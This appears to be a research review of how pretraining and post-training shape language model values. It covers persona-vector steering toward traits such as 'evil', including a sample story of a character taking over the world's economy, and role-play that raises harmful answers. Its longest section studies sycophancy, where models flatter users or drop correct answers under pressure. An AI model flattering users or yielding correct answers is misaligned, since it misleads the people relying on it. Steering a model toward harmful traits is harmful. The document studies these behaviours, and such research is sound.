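Christian and colleagues conclude that preference training cannot readily overcome such biases. This seems too strong for Llama and Gemma, since 100,000 preference pairs is not many by current standards; OLMo 3's developers used about 260,000. But two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included a term that preserves the original model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its biases too.

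Two features of the experiment could have made the gap more durable. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, so full training might have changed the models more. They also started from instruction-tuned models, so Meta's and Google's own post-training could have contributed to the gap. That post-training probably didn't create the whole gap, because the pretrained versions already differed in the same direction.

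Reward models may also inherit a bias toward familiar writing. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that reward models rank replies from their own base model's family slightly higher on average. They also found that reward models favor or penalize the writing styles of particular language models.

### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) started from true base models. They studied cognitive biases, systematic errors in judgment such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". These biases aren't values, but the same study design applies to any disposition.

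The researchers fine-tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and Google's older T5 11B, on two instruction datasets. Tülu 2 consists mostly of conversations, and Flan consists of more than a thousand standard language tasks. They trained each base model on each dataset three times with different random seeds, making twelve models, and tested them for 32 biases. Each test compares answers to a neutral question with answers to a version designed to trigger the bias. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model makes the error people tend to make.

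The table shows averages over the three seeds for four of the biases.

| Bias | OLMo + Tülu 2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tülu 2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (the wording of a choice changes the answer) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief (judging valid arguments by whether they are believable) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Negativity (giving bad news more weight) | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

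Framing and belief bias depend almost entirely on the base model, while loss aversion and negativity depend almost entirely on the instruction data.

To compare the whole pattern of biases, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and asked which grouping of the points was tighter. Their main measure, the silhouette score, is calculated for each model as

(b − a)/max(a, b),

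where *a* is its average distance to the other models in its own group and *b* its average distance to the models in the other group. A score of 1 would mean perfectly separate groups. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014.

They conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases, but the base model's effect is only modestly larger than that of the instruction data. Models with the same base were only about 11 percent closer together than models with different bases. In the published averages, changing the base model had a larger effect than changing the instruction data on 18 of the 32 biases and a smaller effect on 13, with one tie. The average difference was 0.10 between base models and 0.07 between datasets, and random variation inflates both figures. For example, three runs of OLMo on the same Tülu 2 data scored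 −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on preference for the status quo.

Differences in ability probably don't explain the result, since all four combinations scored between 46 and 51 percent on MMLU. But OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so "pretraining" here includes more than the training text. The experiment also used LoRA, so Itzhak and colleagues repeated the analysis on six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral. These models again grouped more strongly by base model (0.096) than by instruction data (0.014).

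The base models showed almost none of this difference before fine-tuning. On belief bias, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, while the chat versions their developers released scored −0.32 and 0.50, respectively. So a base model can influence a chat model's disposition even when a test of the base model doesn't detect that disposition.

### Honest or kind

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle a conflict between values, which one-word answers can't show. In each situation, someone asks for an opinion on, say, a cake that deserves one star out of five. The model chooses its reply from four descriptions and their negations. "Amazing" would be kind but false, while "not amazing" is true and spares the baker's feelings.

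To turn these choices into values, they used a formula that psychologists developed for polite speech in people. The probability of reply *u* when the true rating is *s* is

P(u | s) ∝ exp(α · [w₁ · information + w₂ · kindness + w₃ · presentation]).

Information is high when a listener could work out the true rating from the reply, and kindness is high when the reply suggests a good rating. Presentation is high when the reply makes the speaker appear to strike a chosen balance between honesty and kindness. That balance, φ, runs from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all honesty). The number α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best reply. Murthy and colleagues looked for the value of φ and the weights on information, kindness and presentation that best fit each model's choices.

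Researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using both DPO and PPO, for a total of eight runs. Each run had one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies and one of preference training. The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. UltraFeedback raised the weight on information in both families, and HH-RLHF raised the weight on kindness. But with either dataset and either method, Qwen ended with more weight on information than Llama and less on presentation.

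The exception is φ. After DPO, Qwen's φ was close to 1 on both datasets while Llama's was more balanced, but all four PPO runs ended at about 0.7. So the choice of algorithm could remove a family difference. The PPO runs used a reward model that started as Llama 3 8B. If reward models inherit values, this one may have pulled Qwen toward Llama's balance, though Murthy and colleagues did not test this.

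They suggest that the base model and its pretraining data may matter more than the preference data or the algorithm. But both models had already been through their developers' own post-training, so the experiment shows only that one more round of training didn't erase the difference between them. This is weaker evidence about pretraining than Itzhak and colleagues provide.

### What could cause the family differences

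Two models from different families can both change a lot during the same post-training and still differ, so the size of the gap between them is a poor guide to how much of either model's values came from pretraining. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* followed a single base model, OLMo 3 7B, through every stage of post-training. It ranked 265 values by how the model's replies to 43,960 requests traded one value off against another. The ranking changed markedly during the final round of supervised fine-tuning, when safety-related values rose, and again during DPO, when they fell. It changed much less during reinforcement learning. The large effect of supervised fine-tuning fits what Bhatia and colleagues found for political opinions.

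It is also hard to tell what causes a difference between families, because Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ in corpus, tokenizer, architecture and training method. Tice and colleagues isolated the effect of text about AI systems by pretraining the same network on different corpora. Itzhak and colleagues rejected this approach as too expensive for studying cognitive biases, and nobody seems to have tried it for agency and communion.

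Pretraining and post-training are hard to separate for Qwen. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), Alibaba used its earlier Qwen2 chat models to filter and balance Qwen2.5's pretraining data and to write some of it. Qwen's strong lean toward communion could therefore have come from the web, from an earlier chat model's selection of web pages, or from text that such a model wrote.

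## Traits as directions inside base models

Personality tests and word rankings rely on a model's answers. Researchers who have a model's parameters can also look for a trait in the network's internal state as it generates text. They have found directions for several traits in base models, some of which are present very early in pretraining, and shifting the internal state along one of these directions strengthens the trait. This is good evidence that base models represent the traits, but weak evidence about which traits they show by default.

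### Finding a persona vector

For each token, every layer of a network produces an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer takes as input. An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the difference between two activations is a direction in that space. A persona vector is the direction from activations on text without a trait to activations on text with it. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 for chat models, using a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) to bring out the trait.

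Base models aren't trained to follow system prompts, so *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (May 2026) gives them a third-person character description instead. In one description for the trait "evil", a man named Alex enjoys making others suffer, and in its counterpart he tries to keep everyone safe. The prompt then introduces a situation, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside", and the model continues the text.

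Five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations give 100 prompts of each kind. GPT-4.1-mini scores the continuations from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only coherent ones that show the intended character. They then average the activations at one layer over the words the model wrote. If h₊ is the average for continuations with the trait and h₋ the average for the opposite, the persona vector is

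v = h₊ − h₋.

To steer the model, they add a scaled copy of v to the activation h at that layer for every token it writes:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖.

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, μ is the typical length of the model's activations at that layer, and c sets the strength. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 3) for the trait and (1, −1) for its opposite. Then v is (3, 4), which has length 5. If a typical activation has length 20 and c is 0.5, steering adds (6, 8), which is half as long as the activation. Activation lengths change a lot during pretraining, and multiplying by μ keeps the effect of steering comparable between checkpoints. A negative c weakens the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a possible remedy when fine-tuning has changed a model's character for the worse.

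### When the directions appear

The researchers applied this method to 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. They steered each checkpoint with its own vector on 20 new situations, sampling ten continuations of each. The table shows how many points steering added to the average trait score. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

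| Tokens of training | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion | 9.7 | 12.1 | 16.9 | no vector |
| 41.9 billion | 11.5 | 20.9 | 22.5 | −1.0* |
| 415 billion | 15.6 | 42.5 | 27.1 | 4.7 |
| 1.25 trillion | 16.6 | 22.1 | 31.5 | 2.1* |
| 5.93 trillion | 19.0 | 30.4 | 32.0 | 8.9 |
| 6.08 trillion (final base model) | 16.5 | 16.2 | 38.1 | 5.3 |

At 4.2 billion tokens, the model's text was too incoherent to yield any vectors. By 12.6 billion, three of the four traits had usable vectors. That is within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, but still about as much text as 95,000 books. The directions may exist earlier, since the method can't detect them until the model writes coherently about Alex.

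After 21 billion tokens of training, the unsteered model continued the prompt "If Alex found a security vulnerability in a major system" with advice on protecting yourself. With the evil vector added, the model wrote that Alex took control of the system and then of the world's economy.

Steering produced little humor, never adding more than 8.9 points. The vector from 21 billion tokens produced mild absurdity at best, such as a history of the internet that begins with a troll named Squid. The researchers suggest that humor requires skills the model was still acquiring. But they steered toward humor less strongly (c = 0.3 instead of 0.5) and at a different layer, which could partly explain the weaker effect.

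The individual figures are noisy. For example, the effect for sycophancy fell from 36.2 to 16.2 points over the last 50 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of training. The paper describes evil as reaching full strength by about 12 billion tokens, but its figures suggest a somewhat later point. The effect for evil was 9.7 and 8.7 points at the first two usable checkpoints, then averaged about 16 from 29 billion tokens onward with no clear upward trend.

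The content of the evil trait also changed during training. The researchers sorted the evil continuations using the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, retaliation for wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal, and sadism. Sadism became more common early in training, while wounded pride and idealism stayed rare throughout.

### Early directions in the finished chat model

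To compare a vector *a* from one checkpoint with a vector *b* from another, the researchers used the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The earliest vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with those of the final base model, and the figure rose steadily during training. Two random directions in a space this large would have a cosine close to zero, so the early vectors clearly resemble the final ones. They are still mostly different, since a cosine of 0.3 means that only 9 percent of a vector's squared length lies along the other direction.

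The researchers then used vectors from base checkpoints to steer the finished chat model, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, in its normal chat format.

| Source of the vector | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion tokens | 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.8* | no vector |
| 41.9 billion | 0.9 | 3.2 | −0.4* | 0.0* |
| 415 billion | 2.1 | 7.2 | 1.2* | 0.2* |
| 2.97 trillion | 4.8 | 11.1 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
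| 6.08 trillion | 11.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 1.2 |

The paper concludes that directions from early pretraining still steer the chat model. This is fair for sycophancy, but the earliest evil vector added only 0.09 points out of 100, a change that was statistically significant only because it was consistent across prompts. The impoliteness vectors had no significant effect until almost halfway through pretraining. A safer conclusion is that a related direction exists early and most of its ability to steer the chat model develops later.

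### What post-training does to the directions

The paper also finds that most of the suppression of these traits happens during DPO. For each stage, the next table gives the effect of a vector taken from that stage's own model, then the effect of the final base model's vector.

| Trait | After SFT | After DPO | Finished chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 32.3 / 24.0 | 17.2 / 12.6 | 19.4 / 11.3 |
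| Sycophantic | 41.5 / 9.8 | 26.1 / 7.7 | 20.1 / 7.1 |
| Impolite | 2.5 / 20.0 | 17.8 / 10.3 | 20.6 / 9.6 |
| Humorous | 23.3 / 6.4 | 11.0 / 3.2 | 8.6 / 1.2 |

DPO roughly halved the effect of the base model's vector for three traits and cut it by a fifth for sycophancy. Reinforcement learning then changed little except the effect for humor. When each stage's model is steered with its own vectors, the effect rises after SFT and falls after DPO. The final chat model's evil vector has an effect of 19.4 points on that model, close to the 16.5 points that the base model's vector has on the base model.

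Impoliteness follows a different pattern. The SFT model's own vector had almost no effect, which the paper attributes to the polite style of the SFT examples. But the base model's vector, applied more strongly and at a different layer, raised the same model's impoliteness score by 20 points. SFT may have made it harder to collect good examples of rudeness without removing the direction.

The paper attributes the drop for evil and sycophancy to preference data that discourage harmful content. This doesn't explain why humor also fell by half. DPO may have made the model harder to steer in general. These figures measure how strongly a model responds to steering, which can change separately from its default behavior. OLMo 3's tested sycophancy, for instance, rose sharply during SFT.

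Post-training appears to have changed the trait directions, so the table doesn't support the word "only" in the paper's summary, "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume." At the same strength, the chat model's own vector had nearly three times the effect of the base model's for sycophancy, and about seven times for humor. Some of the difference could come from the change of format, from stories about Alex to chat replies.

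### The same experiment on Apertus

The researchers repeated the work on Apertus 8B, using 15 checkpoints. The first available checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4 percent of pretraining, which is too late to confirm how early the directions form. At that point, steering already added 10.9 points for evil and 22.9 for impoliteness. Humor was easier to steer than in OLMo 3, so the weak effect in OLMo 3 may not generalize to other models.

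In the Apertus chat model, vectors for sycophancy and impoliteness worked well if they came from pretraining checkpoints at 2.9 trillion tokens or later, adding 17 to 39 points. Vectors for evil never added more than 9.2 points, and the one from the final base model added 4.5. Neighboring checkpoints sometimes gave very different results. The sycophancy vector from 1.7 trillion tokens added 30.5 points, while the one from 2.1 trillion added 0.2.

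### Controls, judges and the meaning of one direction

A large enough push in any direction might disrupt a model's writing and change its scores. To check this, the researchers steered OLMo 3 with random vectors as long as the trait vectors, and with vectors computed from the usual continuations after the "trait" and "opposite" labels were randomly swapped. Neither control raised the trait scores much. The trait vectors had effects three to ten times as large, so the effects depend on the trait and are not a side effect of disturbing the network.

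The choice of judge affects the measured size of a steering effect more than the direction of the trait vector. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced GPT-4.1-mini as judge, the new vectors had a cosine of at least 0.93 with the old ones for every trait. But in one test of evil in dialogue, steering added about 46 points with DeepSeek as judge and 19 with GPT. Human raters agreed with GPT-4.1-mini 91 percent of the time, but only easy comparisons were tested, in which it had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. The agreement rate is therefore little help in judging whether a difference of a few points is real.

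Steering also works unevenly, which averages can hide. In the final base model, the evil vector added 11.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 26.5. The figures would be similar if about one continuation in eight turned thoroughly evil and the rest stayed the same. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors from all seven kinds of prompt they tried worked on average but often had the opposite effect on single examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering often does not carry over to different prompts.

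A trait can also have more than one direction. For evil, the OLMo 3 researchers made vectors from dialogues, short stories and character descriptions. The cosines between the three were all below 0.5, yet each vector raised evil in the other formats, though one result was just short of significance. The dialogue vector brought out more harm in the name of an ideal and very little sadism.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. For a small push, the change in a model's output is approximately

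αJv,

where α is the strength and J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to changes in the activation. If some other vector u has Ju = 0, then v + u has the same effect as v, so steering alone can't reveal which of them the network uses. In tests on two chat models and five traits, adding a random perpendicular vector made little difference. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods. For sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, the two pointed in largely opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54) but had similar effects. That would also happen if neither vector had much effect at the strengths they used, so the derivation is more convincing than this example.

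The evidence on how trait directions form in pretraining is also narrow. It covers two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and four traits, three of which are faults. Nobody has tracked honesty, curiosity or caution through pretraining in this way.

### The assistant's direction in base models

*The Assistant Axis*, from January 2026, looks for a whole character instead of a single trait. The researchers had chat models play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They also recorded answers in the models' normal assistant character. The axis is

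average activation as the assistant − average activation across the roles.

Pushing a chat model's activations toward the role-playing end makes the model more likely to claim to be someone else, sometimes with a human name and career.

To find out what this direction represents before post-training, the researchers took it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the corresponding base models at different strengths. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times for each opening at each strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the completions into categories.

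Steering toward the assistant end made both models write more often as helpful people, such as therapists, consultants and coaches. Their narrators were less likely to have a religious or spiritual purpose and more likely to describe themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's narrators also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious.

The researchers infer that the assistant character draws on helpful human characters from pretraining and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, later. The results fit the first claim well, but the second is harder to judge because an opening like "My job is to" suggests a human speaker from the start. The job categories also didn't include AI systems, but the researchers chose the categories after summarizing the completions, so AI narrators were probably rare.

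The result also depends on the exact direction. The researchers tried a second direction, the one along which the roles differ most. In base Gemma, it made professional occupations more common but those in mental health less common, which the assistant axis had not done. In Llama 3.1, it didn't clearly separate the assistant from other characters, and the results were ambiguous.

According to the paper, the researchers fed Gemma's base model replies written by its chat version, recorded the base model's activations, and computed the main directions of variation between roles. This is narrower than Anthropic's summary, which describes them as extracting the axis from base models too. The top three directions had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model. The base model therefore distinguishes these characters in much the same way as the chat model when processing their replies.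 This doesn't show that it would produce any of the characters itself, because it didn't write the replies.

Steering a base model with a chat model's vector has the same limitation. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) found that vectors from instruction-tuned models could make base models follow instructions better than the base models' own vectors did. So a chat model's vector can bring out behavior that researchers would not have found from the base model's own activations.

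### Representing a trait and leaning toward it

Negating a persona vector that points from harmless text to evil text gives one that points from evil to harmless. Finding such a vector therefore can't show which kind of text a model tends to write. Base models can write both cruel and kind characters, so they would naturally have a direction that separates the two.

Unsteered scores give a better idea of what the model writes by default. When the prompt said nothing about Alex's character, the final OLMo 3 base model scored 1.5 out of 100 for evil. In the dialogue and story formats it scored 1.3 and 1.9. The model had a usable evil direction but almost never wrote an evil Alex without steering. These prompts don't mention AI, so the scores don't show what the model would write as an AI assistant.

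A direction can exist in a base model without producing the behavior it produces after fine-tuning. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model stops partway through a problem, writes something like "Wait", and tries another approach. They gave the same reasoning text to base Llama 3.1 8B and to a version fine-tuned for reasoning, then computed a vector from each model's activations shortly before the backtracking began. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Either vector made the reasoning model backtrack more, but neither ever made the base model backtrack.

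Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning attached a new behavior to a direction that already existed. Steering a chat model with a base model's vector is therefore weaker evidence that the base model already had the trait, since the direction may have had a different role before post-training. They studied only one reasoning model, and backtracking is a problem-solving habit, so character traits may behave differently. Unlike Ward and colleagues' vector, the OLMo 3 vectors affected the base model's own writing.

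Measuring a model's leaning would require recording where its activations fall along a direction when nobody is steering it. *The Assistant Axis* does this for chat models. Researchers gave a model a role in the first turn of a conversation and asked it a harmful question in the second. The further its first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often it answered harmfully, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Position only partly predicted harmful answers, because the "angel" and "demon" roles lay about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave many more harmful answers.

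## Sycophancy before preference training

Researchers have followed sycophancy through training more closely than most traits, but their results seem to conflict. Some find that base models already side with the user, while others find that base models hardly respond to the user at all. The results differ partly because the word covers several behaviors that don't all appear at the same stage: agreeing with an opinion, following a hint in a question, dropping a correct answer under pressure, and flattering people who ask for advice.

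### Do base models side with the user?

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models questions that began with a short biography of the user, including the user's opinion on the topic. The larger models mostly chose the answer that matched this opinion. Models with no reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) behaved much the same as models trained with it. The researchers suggested that base models learn this from discussion sites, where people often talk to others who share their views.

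The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist doubted the result because the prompt labeled the speakers as a human and an assistant but didn't indicate the assistant's character, so a good predictor should have allowed for assistants who disagree. nostalgebraist tested OpenAI's base models on Perez's questions about language research and found that the models sided with the user roughly 50 to 57 percent of the time, where 50 percent is neutral. Two later models with post-training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, sided with the user about 94 percent of the time. An early fine-tuned model did so only 53 percent of the time, so not every kind of post-training produced the effect.

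Perez's team counted how often a model preferred the user's side, while nostalgebraist averaged the probabilities the model gave to that side. A model that gives the user's side a probability of 55 percent on every question would score 100 percent by the first method and 55 percent by the second. This difference could have explained the gap, but rescoring the OpenAI results with Perez's method barely changed them. Copying the exact wording of Anthropic's prompt also made little difference.

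Another suspicion was that Anthropic's "zero RLHF" models were not base models. In earlier work, Anthropic had fine-tuned models before RLHF to behave as they would after reading fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. A model trained this way would already have learned to play an assistant, so its agreeableness would be no surprise. Perez replied that the team had not used this step. Anthropic has not released the models, so outsiders can't check what else might have set them apart from OpenAI's.

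Newer open base models fall between the two results. Yang and colleagues gave Perez's questions to the base versions of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1, and the models agreed with the user 71 to 72 percent of the time. In a separate check, the researchers first showed the models five sample questions whose answers alternated between agreeing and disagreeing with the user, then measured the probabilities of the answer letters. The models still gave the user's side an average probability of 68 to 80 percent.

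Newer corpora contain far more assistant text than those of 2020, which may explain part of the rise. The prompt may also contribute. It presents a biography, a question and the word "Answer:", but does not mention an assistant. A base model could reasonably continue with the answer the person in the biography would give, and this would count as sycophancy even though the model was only keeping a character consistent.

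### Gap, push and flip

A model's answer can change because the user's suggestion had a strong effect or because the model only weakly favored its original answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters from five lineages (OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral). The 13 include four base models, because Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1's base model.

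The researchers used four sets of multiple-choice questions. They presented each question alone, then again with a sentence in front of it, such as "I think the answer is B". They used forty such sentences, which differed in who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how strongly they stated it. Each time, they measured the model's probability for each answer letter.

Let *a* be the model's own answer and *x* the suggested one. If p₀ is a probability without the suggestion and p is the probability with it, then

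gap before = log p₀(a) − log p₀(x),

gap after = log p(a) − log p(x),

push = gap before − gap after.

The gap is how firmly the model prefers its own answer to the suggested answer, *x*, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that gap. The model flips when *x* becomes its most probable answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap. The table shows two invented models that start with the correct answer and receive the same wrong suggestion.

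| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, before → after | 60% → 35% | 97% → 81% |
| Suggested answer, before → after | 20% → 45% | 1% → 17% |
| Gap, before → after | 1.10 → −0.25 | 4.57 → 1.56 |
| Push | 1.35 | 3.01 |
| Flip? | yes | no |

The suggestion shifts the chat model more than twice as far as the base model, but only the base model changes its answer. Counting changed answers would therefore make the chat model look less sycophantic.

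The real models followed this pattern. Post-training made the typical lead of a model's answer over the runner-up two to twenty times larger, while accuracy rose by only a few points on three of the four question sets. When the suggestion came before the question, chat models flipped less often than their base versions, even though the suggestion shifted their preferences between answers no less. According to Yao and colleagues, another 2026 study, by De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, similarly found that instruction tuning mainly makes models firmer.

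Greater firmness also makes a chat model less likely to correct its wrong answers. When its preferred answer has a large lead over the alternatives, the model will ignore a hint whether the hint is right or wrong.

### Claims in the question

Yao and colleagues ranked the sentences in a "ladder" by how far each pushed a model that had the right answer toward a wrong one. To test whether post-training changes the order, they made ten comparisons, such as whether the user's insistence moves the model more than a professor's statement, and whether a professor's statement moves it more than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. They checked each comparison in five pairs of base and released models on four question sets. The direction of the difference was the same before and after post-training in 196 of the 200 cases.

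That figure overstates how similar the ladders are. It covers only the ten comparisons that the paper's argument uses, out of 120 possible pairs among the sixteen sentences in its main chart. Some of those ten would be hard to reverse, such as a claim having more effect than a bare mention. Yao and colleagues report that the order did change in the middle of the ladder.

Much of what looks like deference in a base model is a tendency to repeat a letter that has just appeared in the text. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" asserts nothing about the answer, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. A professor's opinion or the user's own added only about one unit of log-odds to this effect, which multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by 2.7. A suggestion from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time" had about the same effect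 as the bare mention.

Post-training increased the extra weight given to the professor and the user to between two and four units in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but hardly changed it in the Llama lineage. It also introduced a small discount for the unreliable stranger, which was absent from every base model, even at 72 billion parameters.

Larger base models give more relative weight to expertise before any post-training, although the total effect of a suggestion doesn't shrink with size. In Llama 3.1, the user's opinion outweighed the professor's by 0.75 units at 8 billion parameters and by 0.13 at 70 billion. In Qwen2.5, the user's opinion outweighed the professor's by 0.5 units in the smaller model, while the professor's outweighed the user's by 0.5 in the larger one.

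The question-and-claim format is similar to those used by Perez and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues, whose 2023 study found sycophancy in Google's PaLM base models. This kind of agreement seems to exist before post-training.

### Objections after the answer

Yao and colleagues also challenged models that had already answered. Their plainest challenge was "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and suggests no other answer. They sorted the questions each model had answered correctly into five groups by the size of the model's gap, to compare models at similar levels of certainty.

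The base versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral dropped no more than 20 percent of their correct answers in any group. Qwen2.5's base version dropped more than 20 percent in its two least certain groups. All three dropped almost none of their most certain answers. OLMo 2's base model couldn't be included because it stopped replying with a letter.

The released chat models gave up more than half of their least certain answers, and Llama 3.1 Instruct gave up nearly all of them. Even for the most certain answers, the rate ranged from 6 to 52 percent. This behavior was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint gave up answers most often, and DPO then reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at every stage.

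Base models kept their answers less consistently when the user's second message named a different one. Llama 3.1's base model switched to it about half the time, however certain it had been. Mistral's base model switched only when it was uncertain. Among the chat models, OLMo 2 changed all of the answers it had been most certain of, and Mistral Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct changed nearly all of theirs. The same sentence had rarely changed such answers when it was placed before the question. Yao and colleagues describe this as compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would switch less often when it was more certain.

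Qwen2.5 Instruct changed nearly all of its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its most certain ones, which it defended better than its base model did. Post-training therefore doesn't have to make a model comply indiscriminately, although the study doesn't show which part of Qwen's training prevented this.

One result that seems to contradict the finding that base models hold firm may come from chat models. Yao and colleagues cite *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) as showing that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandon about half their answers after a bare challenge (40.7 percent for Gemma 3 and 51.7 percent for Llama 3.2). In that paper's tables, however, "base" means a model without the steering intervention. The sample replies include "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", which sounds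 like a chat model. If so, the rates fit Yao and colleagues' results well.

### Three benchmarks at each stage

Yao and colleagues' tests allow only one-letter answers. Yang and colleagues let models write full replies, and compared base, SFT, preference-trained and final checkpoints on three published benchmarks:

- SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question after a rebuttal.
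- The Perez questions measure how often the model sides with an opinion in the user's biography.
- ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in replies to requests for advice, to loaded statements, and to forum posts whose authors other members had judged to be in the wrong.

| Benchmark | Model | Base (%) | SFT (%) | Preference training (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
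| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, which most models have largely acquired by the end of SFT.

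On the opinion questions, each base model's agreement rate was already about half as far above the neutral 50 percent as the final model's. SmolLM3's rate rose the rest of the way before SFT began. It reached 96 percent during an intermediate stage of training on reasoning examples, then fell slightly.

Social sycophancy depends more on SFT, but its components develop differently during training. The next table gives the range across the three models, counting only coherent replies to open-ended requests for advice. The human figures come from people's answers to the same requests.

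| Behavior | People (%) | Base (%) | SFT (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating the user's feelings | 19 | 37–47 | 65–84 | 60–88 |
| Avoiding direct guidance | 19 | 37–59 | 88–91 | 88–94 |
| Accepting the user's premise | 63 | 91–94 | 90–96 | 82–96 |

Base models already accept the user's premise nearly every time. This is perhaps to be expected, since they are trained to continue a text in keeping with its opening. Emotional validation and evasive advice mostly begin with SFT.

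The figures for the base models are the least reliable. Only 15 to 48 percent of their replies across the ELEPHANT datasets were coherent and on topic. If all replies are counted, the base models validated the user's feelings 22 to 30 percent of the time, not far above the human rate. A further test asked for a one-word verdict on who was at fault, but it gave no usable result for two of the base models because each gave almost every writer the same verdict. OLMo 3 absolved the writer in 99.7 percent of posts, and SmolLM3 did so in 0.2 percent.

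The averages also understate the effect of preference training, which changed some behaviors a lot but the average score only a little. In OLMo 3's replies to forum posters who were in the wrong, DPO raised validation by 13.6 points and evasiveness by 18.1, and it lowered acceptance of the poster's framing by 17.2. The ELEPHANT average in the main table does not include evasiveness or acceptance of framing. DPO also raised Tülu 3's evasiveness toward these posters by 15.7 points, while its average fell slightly.

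### Why base models give in to rebuttals

On SycEval, base models abandoned 59 to 78 percent of their correct answers. In Yao and colleagues' test with a bare challenge, base models usually kept their correct answers. The difference probably comes from the prompts.

SycEval's rebuttals always name a particular wrong answer. Some add a claim to expertise, an argument or an invented academic citation. For a base model, the prompt then ends with "Revised Answer:". A base model predicts text, and the text after that label is likely to differ from the original answer. The rebuttal has just supplied an alternative. Half of the rebuttals come before the question, when the model has not yet given an answer.

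Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, and their results for it nearly agree when the challenge is similar. When challenged, the model changed 59 percent of its correct answers on SycEval and switched about half the time in Yao and colleagues' test with a named alternative.

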